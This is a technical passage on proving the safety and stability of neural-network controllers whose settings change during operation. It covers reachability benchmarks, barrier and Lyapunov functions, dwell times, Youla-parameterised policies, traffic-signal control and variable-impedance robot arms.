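The number of states doesn't reliably predict how hard verification is. The two navigation networks have the same size and task, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust network about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour. If the settings were divided into 400 slices, each as hard to verify as the original problem, the quadrotor proof would take 16 days.

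The tools also find violations. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each showed that a network flying an airplane with 12 states breaks its limits.

In the aircraft-advice benchmark, the outcome depends on which accelerations the pilot chooses. The tools checked only a pilot who always picks the middle of the allowed values and one who always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the tools proved safety for the first pilot, and CORA and CROWN-Reach found a near-collision for the second. At −19.5 feet per second, both pilots are safe, but these proofs do not cover every sequence of accelerations a pilot could choose.

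Between 2025 and 2026, some proofs became faster, but there were hardly any new ones. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 12 benchmarks and hardware as in 2026, and the four returning tools verified essentially the same cases in both years. JuliaReach's time fell from 232 to 66 seconds for one version of the cart on a spring, and from 40 to 14 minutes for a double pendulum. CROWN-Reach's time for the quadrotor barely changed. A fifth tool, NNV, took 27 seconds for cruise control in 2025 but did not take part in 2026.

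### Proofs without a time limit

A barrier function removes the time limit. To cover a range of settings, we need a function h(x, θ) that satisfies three conditions for every θ in Θ:

- h(x, θ) ≥ 0 for every starting state x.
- h(x, θ) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
- ∇ₓh(x, θ)·f(x, π(x, θ)) ≥ −αh(x, θ), for some α > 0, at every state where h ≥ 0 and slightly beyond.

The last condition has no term for the rate of change of θ because the setting is held constant. The function h can be a neural network. Software that checks a Lyapunov condition over a box of states and settings can check these inequalities the same way.

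In the cruise-control benchmark, the obvious candidate is h = D − 10 − T·v, but it fails. With v_l for the leader's speed, its rate of change is

dh/dt = v_l − v − T·a.

The network's command does not appear here, because it only affects how the acceleration a changes. If the follower is exactly at the required distance, faster than the leader and not yet braking, h will fall whatever the network does. A valid barrier has to include the relative speed and the acceleration, so that the car starts braking earlier.

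The benchmark's leader also needs a different model, because its braking command never ends and the equations would eventually make it drive backwards.

The one-state loop x⁺ = 1.5x − θ tanh x shows how a safe range of settings can differ from a stable one. Suppose the only requirement is that |x| never exceeds 1, and take h = 1 − |x|. In discrete time, it is enough that h ≥ 0 now implies h ≥ 0 at the next step, or

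|1.5x − θ tanh x| ≤ 1 for every |x| ≤ 1.

This holds for θ from about 0.657 to 3.28, although the stable range ends at 2.5. At θ = 3, almost every start leads to a permanent swing between about 0.79 and −0.79. An operator may dislike that swing, but the state never crosses the limit. A single calculation shows that the next state never exceeds 0.8 in size for any gain from 2.5 to 3.

Reachable sets can also provide an invariant set directly. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, trained a network to steer a discrete-time unicycle to a goal at (12, 0), from starting positions with x between 0 and 1 and y between 9 and 10. They computed a box of reachable states for each step and found that the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. From step 22 onward, the vehicle therefore stays in the step-22 box, which runs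 from 8.4 to 13.9 in x and from −0.55 to 0.46 in y and contains neither of the two obstacles. If the boxes before it also miss the obstacles, a check of 22 steps proves safety for all time.

The same test works for a slice of settings when θ is treated as a state that stays constant. To get this result, Chaudhury and colleagues had to add a training penalty on changes between successive boxes late in the run. Without the penalty, sampled trajectories often appeared to stay in an invariant set, but the bounds were too loose to confirm it.

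Harapanahalli and colleagues certify a larger system, a quadrotor with ten states, after less than ten minutes of training. Their certificate shows that neighbouring trajectories approach each other while they remain in a given region. It does not guarantee that they stay there, so it cannot rule out a collision on its own.

### How far the guarantees reach

Without an invariant set, the guarantee ends with the time horizon, and the bounds usually loosen as the horizon grows. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained policies to extend the horizon over which safety can be proved. They proved safety for 80 steps in lane following, 50 in avoiding moving vehicles and 15 for a quadrotor with 12 states. Policies trained with five earlier methods could be proved safe for at most 14 steps on any task.

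In lane following, those earlier policies could be proven safe for at most eight steps, yet at least 99.9 percent of the starting region appeared safe in tests over 500 steps. A short provable horizon is therefore weak evidence that a policy is unsafe. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant set, but argue that it is more practical.

Many proofs also cover only a small set of starting states. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor for the full starting set, which extends 0.4 in each of six directions, but succeeded for a set that extends 0.004 and has a trillionth of the volume. CORA verified a pole balanced on a cart only after reducing each side of the starting box to 40 percent, leaving 2.6 percent of the volume. In the cruise-control benchmark, the follower's starting speeds span just 0.2 metres per second. If drivers can choose set speeds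 from 25 to 35, the proof has to cover a similar range of starting speeds, or it will miss most of the situations in which they use those settings.

The plant model can also change the answer. immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously, whereas the benchmarks specify updates at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum with updates every 0.05 seconds, the other three tools proved that the angle enters its permitted range in time and stays there. With continuous updates, immrax found a run that enters too late. Both results are correct because they apply to different control loops. The immrax result for cruise control also assumes continuous updates.

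Wu and colleagues' proofs apply to neural networks that approximate the plant's real dynamics. Sidrane and colleagues point out that a proof for a model fitted to data does not carry over to the original plant. They instead enclose the plant's own equations. A proof for the enclosure also holds for those equations, but a solver may report a violation that can occur only in the enclosure.

The docking benchmark shows how a tool can fail to prove something that simulations suggest is true. A spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. At the closest starting position, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed there by 2 percent includes speeds above the limit. JuliaReach completed the proof in about seven seconds after its developers halved the range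 of starting velocities.

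## What happens while a setting is being changed?

All the proofs so far keep θ constant for the whole run. When an operator changes a setting, the loop continues from its current state under new equations, and repeated changes can make it diverge even if it is stable at every setting.

Heemels, De Schutter and colleagues (2010), in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis for hybrid dynamical systems*, illustrate this with a standard example of two linear systems, ẋ = A₁x and ẋ = A₂x, where

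A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1],  A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1]

and a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix. Both matrices have eigenvalues of about −1 ± 31.6i, so each system on its own spirals in to zero. The spiral of A₁ is stretched along the x₂ axis and that of A₂ along the x₁ axis. Now suppose A₁ acts whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, and A₂ whenever they have the same sign. From (1, 0), A₁ carries the state to (0, −3.0) in a twentieth of a second, and A₂ then carries it to (−9.1, 0). The distance from zero triples with every quarter-turn, because each system acts only while its stretched spiral is moving outwards.

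The PI loop from the linear examples can diverge in the same way, even when the settings change slowly enough for a person to switch them. With kP = 0, the settings kI = 1 and kI = 5 both pass the Routh-Hurwitz test. If the target needs no steady action and an operator alternates between these settings every 1.5 seconds, the product of the matrices that describe the loop's motion over the two intervals has an eigenvalue of about −1.16. Deviations therefore grow by about 16 percent every three seconds.

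### One sudden change

If the operator changes the setting once and then leaves it alone, the loop converges exactly when its current state lies in the new setting's region of attraction. With a Lyapunov function V(x, θ) that satisfies the frozen-setting condition on a box B, a monitor can accept the change if x is in B and

V(x, θ_new) < ρ_new.

In the one-state loop x⁺ = 1.5x − θ tanh x, the region of attraction is |x| < 4.0 at θ = 2 and |x| < 1.915 at θ = 1. Suppose a disturbance has pushed the state to x = 3 while θ is 2. If the operator then changes θ to 1, the state moves to 3.5 and keeps growing. If θ stays at 2, the state moves to 2.51 and then to 1.79. With V = x² and ρ_new = 1.915² ≈ 3.67, the test rejects the change at x = 3 and x = 2.51 but accepts it at x = 1.79, where V is 3.2, so the change is safe after a wait of two steps.

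When the target changes, the state to test is e, the distance from the new resting point. With θ = 1 and the correction that supplies the right holding action for each target, the same loop is stable at both the old and new targets. But if the loop is at rest and the operator moves the target by 2, e starts at 2 and grows. Two moves of 1 in the same direction succeed, even one time step apart, because e falls from 1 to 0.74 before the second move raises it to 1.74, from which the loop still recovers. Reference governors automate this kind of partial move.

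The test requires knowing the whole state. If sensors measure it with some error, V has to be below ρ_new for every state consistent with the readings.

Safety requires a separate test, such as checking that a barrier function for the new setting satisfies h(x, θ_new) ≥ 0. This test can fail because the new setting changes what counts as safe. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car at the required distance for a time gap of 1.4 seconds is too close as soon as the driver selects 2.2 seconds. A specification for changing settings therefore has to allow the car time to widen the gap.

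### How long to wait between changes

Passing the test at each change does not guarantee convergence if the changes continue. In the example with two matrices, both regions of attraction are the whole plane, so every change passes, yet the state diverges. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Lin and Antsaklis, 2009) attributes such cases to a failure to absorb the energy that frequent switching adds. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) addresses how much time must pass between changes to keep the loop stable, a minimum known as the dwell time.

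A sufficient waiting time follows from two numbers. Suppose that at every setting V falls at a rate of at least λ, so that dV/dt ≤ −λV, and that a change from any θ to any θ′ raises V by at most a factor μ:

V(x, θ′) ≤ μV(x, θ).

Let V₀ be the value just after one change. After a wait of τ seconds, V is at most e^(−λτ)V₀, and just after the next change it is at most μe^(−λτ)V₀. This is less than V₀ if

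τ > ln μ / λ.

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the operator has to wait about 2.8 seconds between changes. The bound on V then falls by only 1.4 percent from one change to the next, compared with two thirds if the operator waits five seconds.

For the two matrices, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² decays exponentially at a rate of exactly 2 under A₁, and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² does the same under A₂. Each function is at most ten times the other, so waiting more than ln 10 / 2, or 1.151 seconds, between switches guarantees convergence. This bound is nearly exact, since switching every 1.142 seconds, after 23 quarter-turns, can still make the state grow by 0.9 percent per interval.

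Heemels and colleagues' theorem requires these conditions at every state. A learned policy usually has a certificate only where V < ρ, but the same waiting time still works if ρ is equal for all settings. If V is below ρ after one change, it is below ρ/μ by the next change, which therefore cannot raise it above ρ. Waiting thus ensures that the acceptance test will pass, so the state does not need to be measured again.

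In discrete time, if V falls by a fraction κ per step, the wait has to exceed ln μ / (−ln(1 − κ)) steps. With μ = 4, this means 14 steps for κ = 0.1 and 1,386 steps for κ = 0.001. A very small κ makes stability at frozen settings easier to prove, but it can make the wait uselessly long. *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that a sufficient dwell time always exists for linear discrete-time systems that are each stable, and that a computer can find one by solving linear matrix inequalities.

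The waiting time depends on both the loop and the choice of V. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Hafstein and Tanwani, 2023) searches for functions that shorten it. Finding the best functions and constants together is a non-convex problem, so they fix μ and use linear programming to find piecewise-linear functions that fall as fast as possible, then repeat this for other values of μ. They report some improvement over earlier bounds, though their algorithm is for linear systems.

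The operator doesn't need to wait between changes if one function V works for every setting, because then μ = 1 and ln μ = 0. In the one-state loop, V = x² falls for every gain between 0.657 and 2.5 while |x| ≤ 1, so the operator may change the gain at every step within that range. Lin and Antsaklis add that a linear system that is stable under arbitrary switching always has such a common function, though not always a quadratic one. One of their examples switches between ẍ = −ẋ − 0.06x and ẍ = −ẋ − 1.94x. It has no common quadratic function, but a piecewise quadratic one proves it stable.

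A minimum wait can be awkward for operators who make several corrections in quick succession. An average dwell time τₐ allows quick corrections but limits the number of changes in t seconds to N₀ + t/τₐ. The same threshold, ln μ / λ, applies to τₐ. With μ = 4 and N₀ = 3, a burst of three changes could raise V by a factor of 64. This increase is temporary if the certificate covers all states, but it can take the system outside the region where a learned policy's certificate is valid.

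A monitor could also record V and use it to decide whether to accept a change of setting. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, considers systems in which a controller, a computer or a human operator may choose the active equations. He requires that each time the system returns to a setting, that setting's V is lower than when the system last left it. If this holds, a state that starts close enough to the target stays close to it. In the diverging example, V₁ is about 9 when A₁ stops acting and about 820 when A₁ is due to start again, so a monitor using this rule would refuse the first return to A₁. To prove convergence as well, Heemels and colleagues require a definite decrease in a setting's V between successive returns to that setting.

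### Gradual changes and rate limits

When θ changes continuously, V changes for two reasons:

dV/dt = ∇ₓV·f(x, π(x, θ)) + (∂V/∂θ)·θ̇,

where θ̇ is the rate at which the setting changes. The first term is the one that the frozen-setting proof makes negative. The second can have either sign, and the faster the setting moves, the larger it gets.

Suppose there is only one setting, the first term is at most −λV, and |∂V/∂θ| ≤ LV for some number L. Then dV/dt ≤ (−λ + L|θ̇|)V, so the loop converges if

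|θ̇| < λ/L.

If θ runs from 0 to 1 and V can grow by a factor of 4 over that range, at a constant percentage rate, then L = ln 4. With λ = 0.5 per second, the rate limit is 0.36 per second. Crossing the whole range takes at least 2.8 seconds, the same as the wait after a sudden change with μ = 4. Software can enforce the limit by moving θ gradually towards the value the operator entered.

With several settings, the permitted rates of change form a box, and a verifier only needs to check dV/dt at its corners. For fixed x and θ, dV/dt is a constant plus a term linear in θ̇, so by the averaging argument from the linear case, if dV/dt is negative at every corner, it is negative throughout the box. Three settings require eight checks for each pair (x, θ). The verifier still has to cover the full range of the settings themselves, because a network can depend on θ in almost any way. In discrete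 time, V(x⁺, θ + δ) is generally not linear in the change δ either, so the verifier would have to treat δ as another input.

A slow change can be less safe than a jump. The PID settings (0, 5, 0) and (4, 41, 4) are both stable, but the loop is unstable from about 7 percent to about 93 percent of the way along the straight line between them. Halfway along, an oscillation doubles in amplitude every 14 seconds. A slower ramp keeps the loop at unstable settings for longer, whereas a single jump skips them. A rate limit therefore protects the loop only if every setting along the path is stable.

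A moving target keeps pushing the loop away from rest. If the target in the corrected one-state loop moves by δ per time step, the error obeys e⁺ = 1.5e − tanh e − δ at θ = 1. For δ = 0.2, the state settles 0.46 behind the target and catches up after the target stops. For δ above about 0.27, no steady lag exists, and the error grows without limit if the target keeps moving. A proof for a moving target can therefore show at best that the error stays bounded during the move.

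### Training a policy for moving parameters

Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, train a policy and a Lyapunov function together for a parameter θ that changes over time. NPV stands for "nonlinear parameter-varying". The parameter belongs to the plant, as the mass of a rocket does while it burns fuel, and the controller measures or estimates it during operation. Both networks receive x and θ as inputs. The Lyapunov function has the form

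V(x, θ) = (φ(x, θ)·x)² + ε‖x‖²,

where φ is a neural network and ε is a small positive constant. V is therefore zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the network's weights. The policy's form guarantees the correct holding action at every θ and keeps the action within its limits. Training only has to make V fall fast enough, with dV/dt ≤ −k₃‖x‖² for some k₃ > 0, at every corner of the rate box.

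Before the main training, the policy learns to imitate a set of linear-quadratic regulators designed at different values of θ. Training then has two stages:

1. The program searches the whole region of interest for pairs (x, θ) that violate the condition, using gradients to make the violation as large as possible. It stores these counterexamples and trains both networks on them. The first stage ends when the violation rate is below 1 percent and the number of stored counterexamples has stopped growing.
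2. The program concentrates on the states where V(x, θ) ≤ ρ for every θ. It removes violations there and lowers V at other sampled states, which enlarges the set.

The resulting set estimates the robust region of attraction, which contains the starting states from which the loop converges for every permitted path of θ. To find the largest V over all θ, the program tries 10 values of θ for a pendulum and 27 combinations for a quadrotor. Niloy and colleagues argue that this is enough because V varies smoothly with θ, but smoothness does not bound the error between the tested values without a numerical limit on the slope of V.

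For the pendulum, θ is the motor's effectiveness, which varies between 0.2 and 1 at up to 0.1 per second. Niloy and colleagues compare their result with the sum-of-squares method from Zhao's *Parameter-Dependent Control Lyapunov Functions for Stabilizing Nonlinear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2025), extended to include the torque limit. Their estimated region is much larger and covers every angle. The sum-of-squares version used fifth-order polynomials whose coefficients could not depend on the angular speed, which keeps the optimisation problem convex.

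The quadrotor has six states, three for position and three for velocity. Its θ consists of three disturbance forces, each between −2 and 2 newtons and changing by at most 0.5 newtons per second. The sum-of-squares method does not apply to this model because the thrust and the tilt angles enter the equations in products and sines.

Niloy and colleagues tested these results but did not prove them. For each system, they generated a million adversarial samples inside the estimated region, and about 1 percent violated the decrease condition by more than a small tolerance. They also simulated a million runs from that region and another million from the whole region of interest, and every run converged. But they report only one path of θ for each system. In the quadrotor's path, θ changed at up to 3.8 newtons per second, over seven times the limit used in training. The quadrotor's success at such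 rates is encouraging evidence about the policy, but the Lyapunov condition was not designed for them.

The choice of region also leaves a gap in the argument. The decrease condition keeps V below ρ only at the current θ, so the state can leave the set where V is below ρ at every θ. With the two matrices, for example, V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 0.1 at (0.316, 0), but a quarter-turn under A₁ takes the state to (0, −0.95), where V₂ is 9. A proof would need V to decrease throughout the larger set where V(x, θ) ≤ ρ at the current θ. This set may be easier for a verifier to handle. Niloy and colleagues say that existing tools do not directly support their smaller set because its definition contains a maximum over all θ.

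The method should also work for operator settings, but this is an inference from the mathematics, which allows θ to enter the closed loop through the policy as well as through the plant. Physics limits how fast a rocket loses mass, but an operator can turn a knob from one end to the other at once, so the panel would need a rate limiter. The method also requires the resting point to be the same for every θ. If the setting is a target value, the resting point moves with it, unless the engineer measures the state relative to the moving target.

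### Gain scheduling and bumpless transfer

Engineers changed controller gains during operation long before learned policies existed. In gain scheduling, they design a linear controller for each of several operating points and switch or interpolate between them using measured quantities, commonly altitude and Mach number for aircraft. They usually check each design at its own operating point and choose scheduling quantities that vary slowly compared with the control loop. But these checks do not cover the settings between operating points, as the PID ramp shows, and "slowly" is only a rule of thumb until someone calculates a rate limit.

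Bumpless transfer prevents a jump in the action when an operator changes a gain or switches between manual and automatic control. In the PI example, holding the output at 1 takes a steady action of 2, so with kI = 1 the accumulated error at rest is 2. Without bumpless transfer, raising kI to 2 makes the integral term jump from 2 to 4. With kP = 1, the output then rises to about 1.49 before returning to its target, even though the loop was on target before the change and both settings are stable.

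The usual remedy is to accumulate kI·e instead of e. The stored quantity is then the integral term itself, which stays at 2 when kI changes, so the output does not jump. Repeated changes can still cause instability. If the operator again alternates kI between 1 and 5 every 1.5 seconds with kP = 0, the error e obeys the same equation as the accumulated error did before, and deviations still grow by 16 percent every three seconds.

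A learned policy without internal memory has no stored integral to adjust. Ramping θ or gradually blending the old setting's action into the new one's can prevent a jump in the policy's action. Each intermediate blend is a new policy that the proofs for the two original settings do not cover. For example, equally blending the actions of the two PID settings on the ramp gives the same controller as the unstable setting halfway between them.

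## Can a controller be built so that every permitted setting is stable?

The methods described so far take a finished policy and look for the settings at which it is stable. An engineer can also build a family of controllers in which every member is stable. If the operator's settings only select a member of that family, nobody has to check each setting.

The one-state plant from the earlier examples, x⁺ = 1.5x + 0.5u, allows a simple version of this. For positive x, an action brings the state at least 10 percent closer to zero if

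−4.8x ≤ u ≤ −1.2x.

If software moves each action the network proposes to the nearest point of this interval, or of the mirrored interval for negative x, the state converges from every starting point, whatever the network's weights and settings, as long as the actuator can deliver the action. At θ = 0.6 and x = 0.9, where the original loop diverged, the software would change the action from −0.86 to −1.08. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) develops this idea for continuous-time plants and makes the correction differentiable, so the network can be trained with it in place.

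This approach requires a known Lyapunov function. The Youla parameterisation, which dates from the 1970s, starts instead from a model of the plant and one controller that already stabilises it.

### The Youla parameterisation

Let the plant be linear, with

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w,  y = Cx + v,

where y is the measurement, w a disturbance and v sensor noise. An observer, which is a copy of the model running alongside the plant, keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and corrects it with each measurement:

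x̂⁺ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂).

The prediction error ỹ = y − Cx̂ is the part of the measurement that the observer did not expect. The controller adds a correction based on this error to an ordinary state feedback:

u = −Kx̂ + Q(ỹ).

The engineer chooses the matrices K and L so that A − BK and A − LC are both stable. Q can then be any stable system, including a neural network. To see why, let x̃ = x − x̂ be the estimation error. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

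x̃⁺ = (A − LC)x̃ + w − Lv,  ỹ = Cx̃ + v.

The action u has cancelled, so nothing that Q does can affect its own input. The state obeys

x⁺ = (A − BK)x + BKx̃ + BQ(ỹ) + w.

Disturbances drive the prediction error, the error drives Q, and Q drives the plant, and no stage feeds back into an earlier one. Each stage is stable, so the whole loop is stable.

In the one-state plant, suppose the sensor measures x exactly and the base controller is u = −2x, which gives x⁺ = 0.5x. The prediction error is then simply the last disturbance. Let Q multiply it by an operator's gain θ. The loop becomes

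x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5θỹ + w,

which is stable for every θ. At θ = −1 the correction removes each disturbance completely after one step. If θ multiplied the measurement x instead, the loop would be x⁺ = (0.5 + 0.5θ)x, which is stable only for −3 < θ < 1.

Every stabilising linear controller can be written in this form. For example, the controller u = −2.4x gives x⁺ = 0.3x + w. To write it in Youla form, let Q reconstruct the state from past prediction errors with q⁺ = 0.3q + ỹ⁺, and output −0.4q. This Q is stable because the closed loop is. The controller u = −0.8x makes deviations grow by 10 percent per step, so the same construction gives an unstable Q.

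*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also states the linear result for nonlinear Q, provided Q is contracting and Lipschitz. A system is contracting if any two runs with the same inputs approach each other exponentially, wherever they start. It is Lipschitz if the change in its outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs, plus an allowance for different starting states. If Q has both properties, so does the closed loop. Conversely, every controller that achieves such a loop has a Youla form.

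An operator's setting can enter Q as an extra input. If Q is contracting for every sequence of inputs, the guarantee also covers changes to that setting during operation. A setting that changes the weights inside Q needs a separate argument, because switching between two stable versions of Q can make its internal state diverge, as in the earlier example with two matrices.

### Nonlinear plants and incomplete measurements

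Barbara and colleagues extend the construction to nonlinear plants whose sensors do not measure the whole state. They allow known external inputs, such as targets, which the base controller, the observer and Q may all receive. Their main theorem rests on four assumptions:

- With the base controller, the closed loop is contracting and responds in a Lipschitz way to disturbances, known inputs and added actions.
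- The observer is contracting and Lipschitz.
- Without disturbances or noise, an observer that starts at the true state predicts the plant exactly.
- The equations are sufficiently smooth.

Even then, the linear result does not carry over completely, because the action no longer cancels from the equation for the estimation error. Their counterexample is the plant x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u − η + w, where η is a known target signal. The error obeys

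x̃⁺ = 0.5|x̃ + x̂| − 0.5|x̂| + w.

The estimate x̂ depends on the action, so Q can now influence its own input. With a steep Q and a constant disturbance of 2, two simulated runs from different starting points never approached each other.

The theorem therefore guarantees only that two runs with the same inputs end up within a distance proportional to the largest disturbance, and that they converge if there is no disturbance. The loop still responds smoothly to known inputs, so an engineer should pass an operator's target to the observer instead of letting it appear as a disturbance. The stronger guarantee holds if all states are measured exactly, or if the gain from added action to prediction error, multiplied by the Lipschitz limit of Q, is below 1.

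In Youla-REN policies, Q is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a network with internal memory whose weights are computed from a list of unrestricted numbers. Any such list gives a contracting and Lipschitz network, so ordinary gradient training always keeps the network in the stable family.

They compared Youla-REN with "residual" policies, in which the learned part acts directly on the measurements. One test used the plant from Doyle's counterexample, for which the optimal controller has almost no stability margin. Some residual policies were unstable during training. Others looked stable over the 100-second training horizon but diverged in longer tests. The Youla-REN policies approached the optimal cost and stayed stable. In another test, the cost penalized only the size of the control actions, so doing nothing would have minimized it but let the plant diverge. Youla-REN reduced the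 cost without losing stability.

The third test used a linear model of a pole balanced on a cart, with a pole mass from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. Because the observer assumed 0.2 kilograms, the added action could affect the prediction error, and Q needed a gain limit. A residual policy with no such limit performed well at most masses but became unstable at the lowest ones. Youla-REN was stable over the whole range and performed nearly as well as the best fixed linear controller designed for each mass. When Barbara and colleagues imposed a similar guarantee on a residual policy, its performance dropped sharply. With the filter settings they report, the permitted gain was about 230 times lower than for Youla-REN.

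### Traffic signals with adjustable weights

In other designs, the learned part only sets the weights between rules that engineers already understand. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) does this for road junctions. In max-pressure control, each junction gives green to the phase, or combination of traffic movements, with the highest pressure. A movement's pressure is its own congestion minus the congestion on the roads it feeds. A phase's pressure is the sum of its movements' pressures, each weighted by how many vehicles that movement can discharge.

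They combine two measures of congestion. One counts vehicles per length of road using detectors, and the other adds up the travel times of vehicles that report their position. At each junction, the controller rescales both sets of phase pressures to run from 0 to 1, then chooses the phase with the largest value of

(1 − α)·P_queue + α·P_time.

Every 15 seconds, a learned policy sets α at each junction to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If a junction has two phases and the two measures disagree, the queue measure determines the choice of phase when α is below 0.5, and the travel-time measure determines it when α is above 0.5.

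Their theorem says that the long-run average number of vehicles stays finite for every demand strictly inside the network's capacity, however α varies between junctions and over time. In the proof, a Lyapunov function V measures congestion, including the vehicles queuing to enter the network. Its expected rate of change is at most C − εZ, where Z is the number of vehicles waiting outside and C and ε are positive constants. Changing the weights raises V by at most a constant J. If the controller may change them every Δ seconds, the long-run average of Z is at most

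C/ε + J/(εΔ).

A change can add only a fixed amount J to V, rather than multiply it by a factor μ as in the earlier dwell-time argument, because the roads inside the network hold a limited number of vehicles. When the outside queue is long enough, V falls by more than J within one interval, so the operator does not have to wait longer between changes.

Zhu and Tan note that the weights may come from a learned policy, a simple rule or any other mechanism that does not use future information. The same argument therefore covers an operator who sets α to 0.6 at one junction, provided the theorem's other conditions hold. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and changes must take effect at the regular decision times. The blended pressure must still choose the phase, and no phase may stay red beyond a fixed limit (180 seconds in the experiments). Traffic must leave each road in order,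 and repeated greens must eventually discharge vehicles. Entering α = 1.2 or holding one phase green past the limit would break these conditions.

The proof depends more on its definition of capacity than on the pressure rule. The roads inside hold limited traffic, so even the worst choice of phase loses only a bounded amount compared with the best. The same inequalities would therefore cover any sequence of phases within the red limit. The queues outside shrink because the definition requires a reference policy that, in every traffic state, reduces them on average once they are long enough. If this requirement is taken literally, a completely full entry road violates it, because no vehicle can enter and the queue outside grows. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about a network close to gridlock.

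It also doesn't show how well a setting performs. In simulations of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China, the average delay was 193 seconds with α fixed at 0 and 175 seconds with α fixed at 0.75, the best fixed value tested. With the learned policy, it was 163 seconds.

### Learned gains inside a stabilising set

A learned policy can also choose the gains of a simple controller. In the PI example, the loop is stable for 0 < kI < 6 + 3kP. An engineer can build this condition into the policy by letting it output a fraction r strictly between 0 and 1 and setting

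kI = r(6 + 3kP).

Under this rule, every setting with a non-negative kP is stable when held fixed, whatever the network outputs. But at kP = 0, alternating kI between 1 and 5 made deviations grow, even though both values satisfy the rule. If the gains change during operation, the controller family must also restrict how they change.

Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, train a robot arm whose stiffness and damping vary during a movement. A stiff arm follows its path closely, and a soft one yields when pushed. In one direction, with no contact force, the tracking error e obeys

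më + d(t)ė + k(t)e = 0,

where m is the desired inertia, d the damping and k the stiffness. With constant positive gains this is always stable. For varying gains, Kumar and Prakash use a condition from earlier work by Kronander and Billard, which requires some constant c > 0 such that at all times

d ≥ cm,  k̇ + cḋ ≤ 2ck.

To see where this comes from, take the Lyapunov function

V = ½m(ė + ce)² + ½(k + cd − c²m)e².

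Differentiating it and substituting the equation of motion gives

dV/dt = −(d − cm)ė² − (ck − ½(k̇ + cḋ))e².

With constant gains, k̇ and ḋ are zero and V cannot increase. Varying gains add the term ½(k̇ + cḋ)e², which is positive when the arm stiffens while it is away from its path, much as stiffening a stretched spring adds energy to it. The second inequality keeps this term smaller than the amount the damping removes.

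Kumar and Prakash use c = 0.05. With constant damping, stiffness may then rise by at most about 10 percent per second, so doubling it from the initial 200 newtons per metre takes at least 6.9 seconds of a 10-second movement. Stiffness may fall at any rate as long as it stays positive, so an operator's stiffness dial would need a rate limiter only for increases. The limit depends heavily on c. With their inertia of 1 and a constant damping of 30, c = 1 also satisfies the first inequality and would allow the stiffness to double in 0.35 seconds, but damping could then never drop below 1.

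To keep every trial inside the certified family, the training program searches over two quantities s₁ and s₂ instead of the gains themselves:

d = cm + s₁²,  k̇ = 2ck − cḋ − s₂².

Squares are never negative, so both inequalities hold for any s₁ and s₂. The construction does not by itself keep the stiffness positive, although Kumar and Prakash claim that it does. With constant damping and s₂² held at 50, a stiffness that starts at 200 falls to zero after 5.1 seconds. An engineer can check in advance whether the stiffness will reach zero, because the gain schedule does not depend on the robot's state.

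They trained the arm in simulation to hand an object to a seated person while avoiding an obstacle, using 50 updates of 12 runs each. When they removed the restriction for the part of the movement after the obstacle, the training cost still fell, but the arm oscillated and its gains grew without bound. On the real robot, the certified policy completed the handover. A separate rule that scales down s₁² and s₂² kept the motors within artificially halved torque limits in five test movements. Without the rule, three of the five exceeded those limits.

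The proof assumes that nothing touches the arm, which Kumar and Prakash acknowledge as a main limitation, but a handover involves contact. They also present a theorem that the tracking error stays bounded when the model is slightly wrong, but its proof requires a margin so large that k + cd must fall throughout the movement. This can hold only for a limited time, and with c = 0.05, stiffness can barely rise. In their experiment, however, the learned stiffness rises near the obstacle.

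### What the restriction costs

The Youla form loses no performance in principle for a linear plant with an exact model. Model errors change this, because the observer then mispredicts the effect of each action and Q's output returns to its input. In the one-state example, suppose the actuator is 10 percent stronger than the model assumes. The prediction error now contains 0.05 times the previous action, and the loop is stable only for

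−11.2 < θ < 13.3.

If the actuator is 50 percent stronger, the range shrinks to −1.6 < θ < 2.7. An engineer who wants one range for all these plants has to use the smallest, and may have to give up settings that work well on the real plant. Barbara and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a good observer, and therefore a good model.

Even if every setting is stable, the state can still exceed its limits. With an exact model and θ = 20, a single disturbance of 0.1 moves the one-state plant to 0.1 and then to 1.05 before it settles. If the state must never exceed 1, this setting is stable but unsafe. Similarly, the traffic theorem bounds an average over time but does not limit any single queue outside the network.

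Some designs include state limits. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a network to imitate a predictive controller, which repeatedly plans ahead within stated limits. If the original controller was designed to tolerate errors up to a prescribed bound, and the network's error stays within that bound throughout the run, the network inherits the controller's guarantees of stability and of staying within the limits. Any adjustment an operator makes to the network's action counts toward the permitted error.

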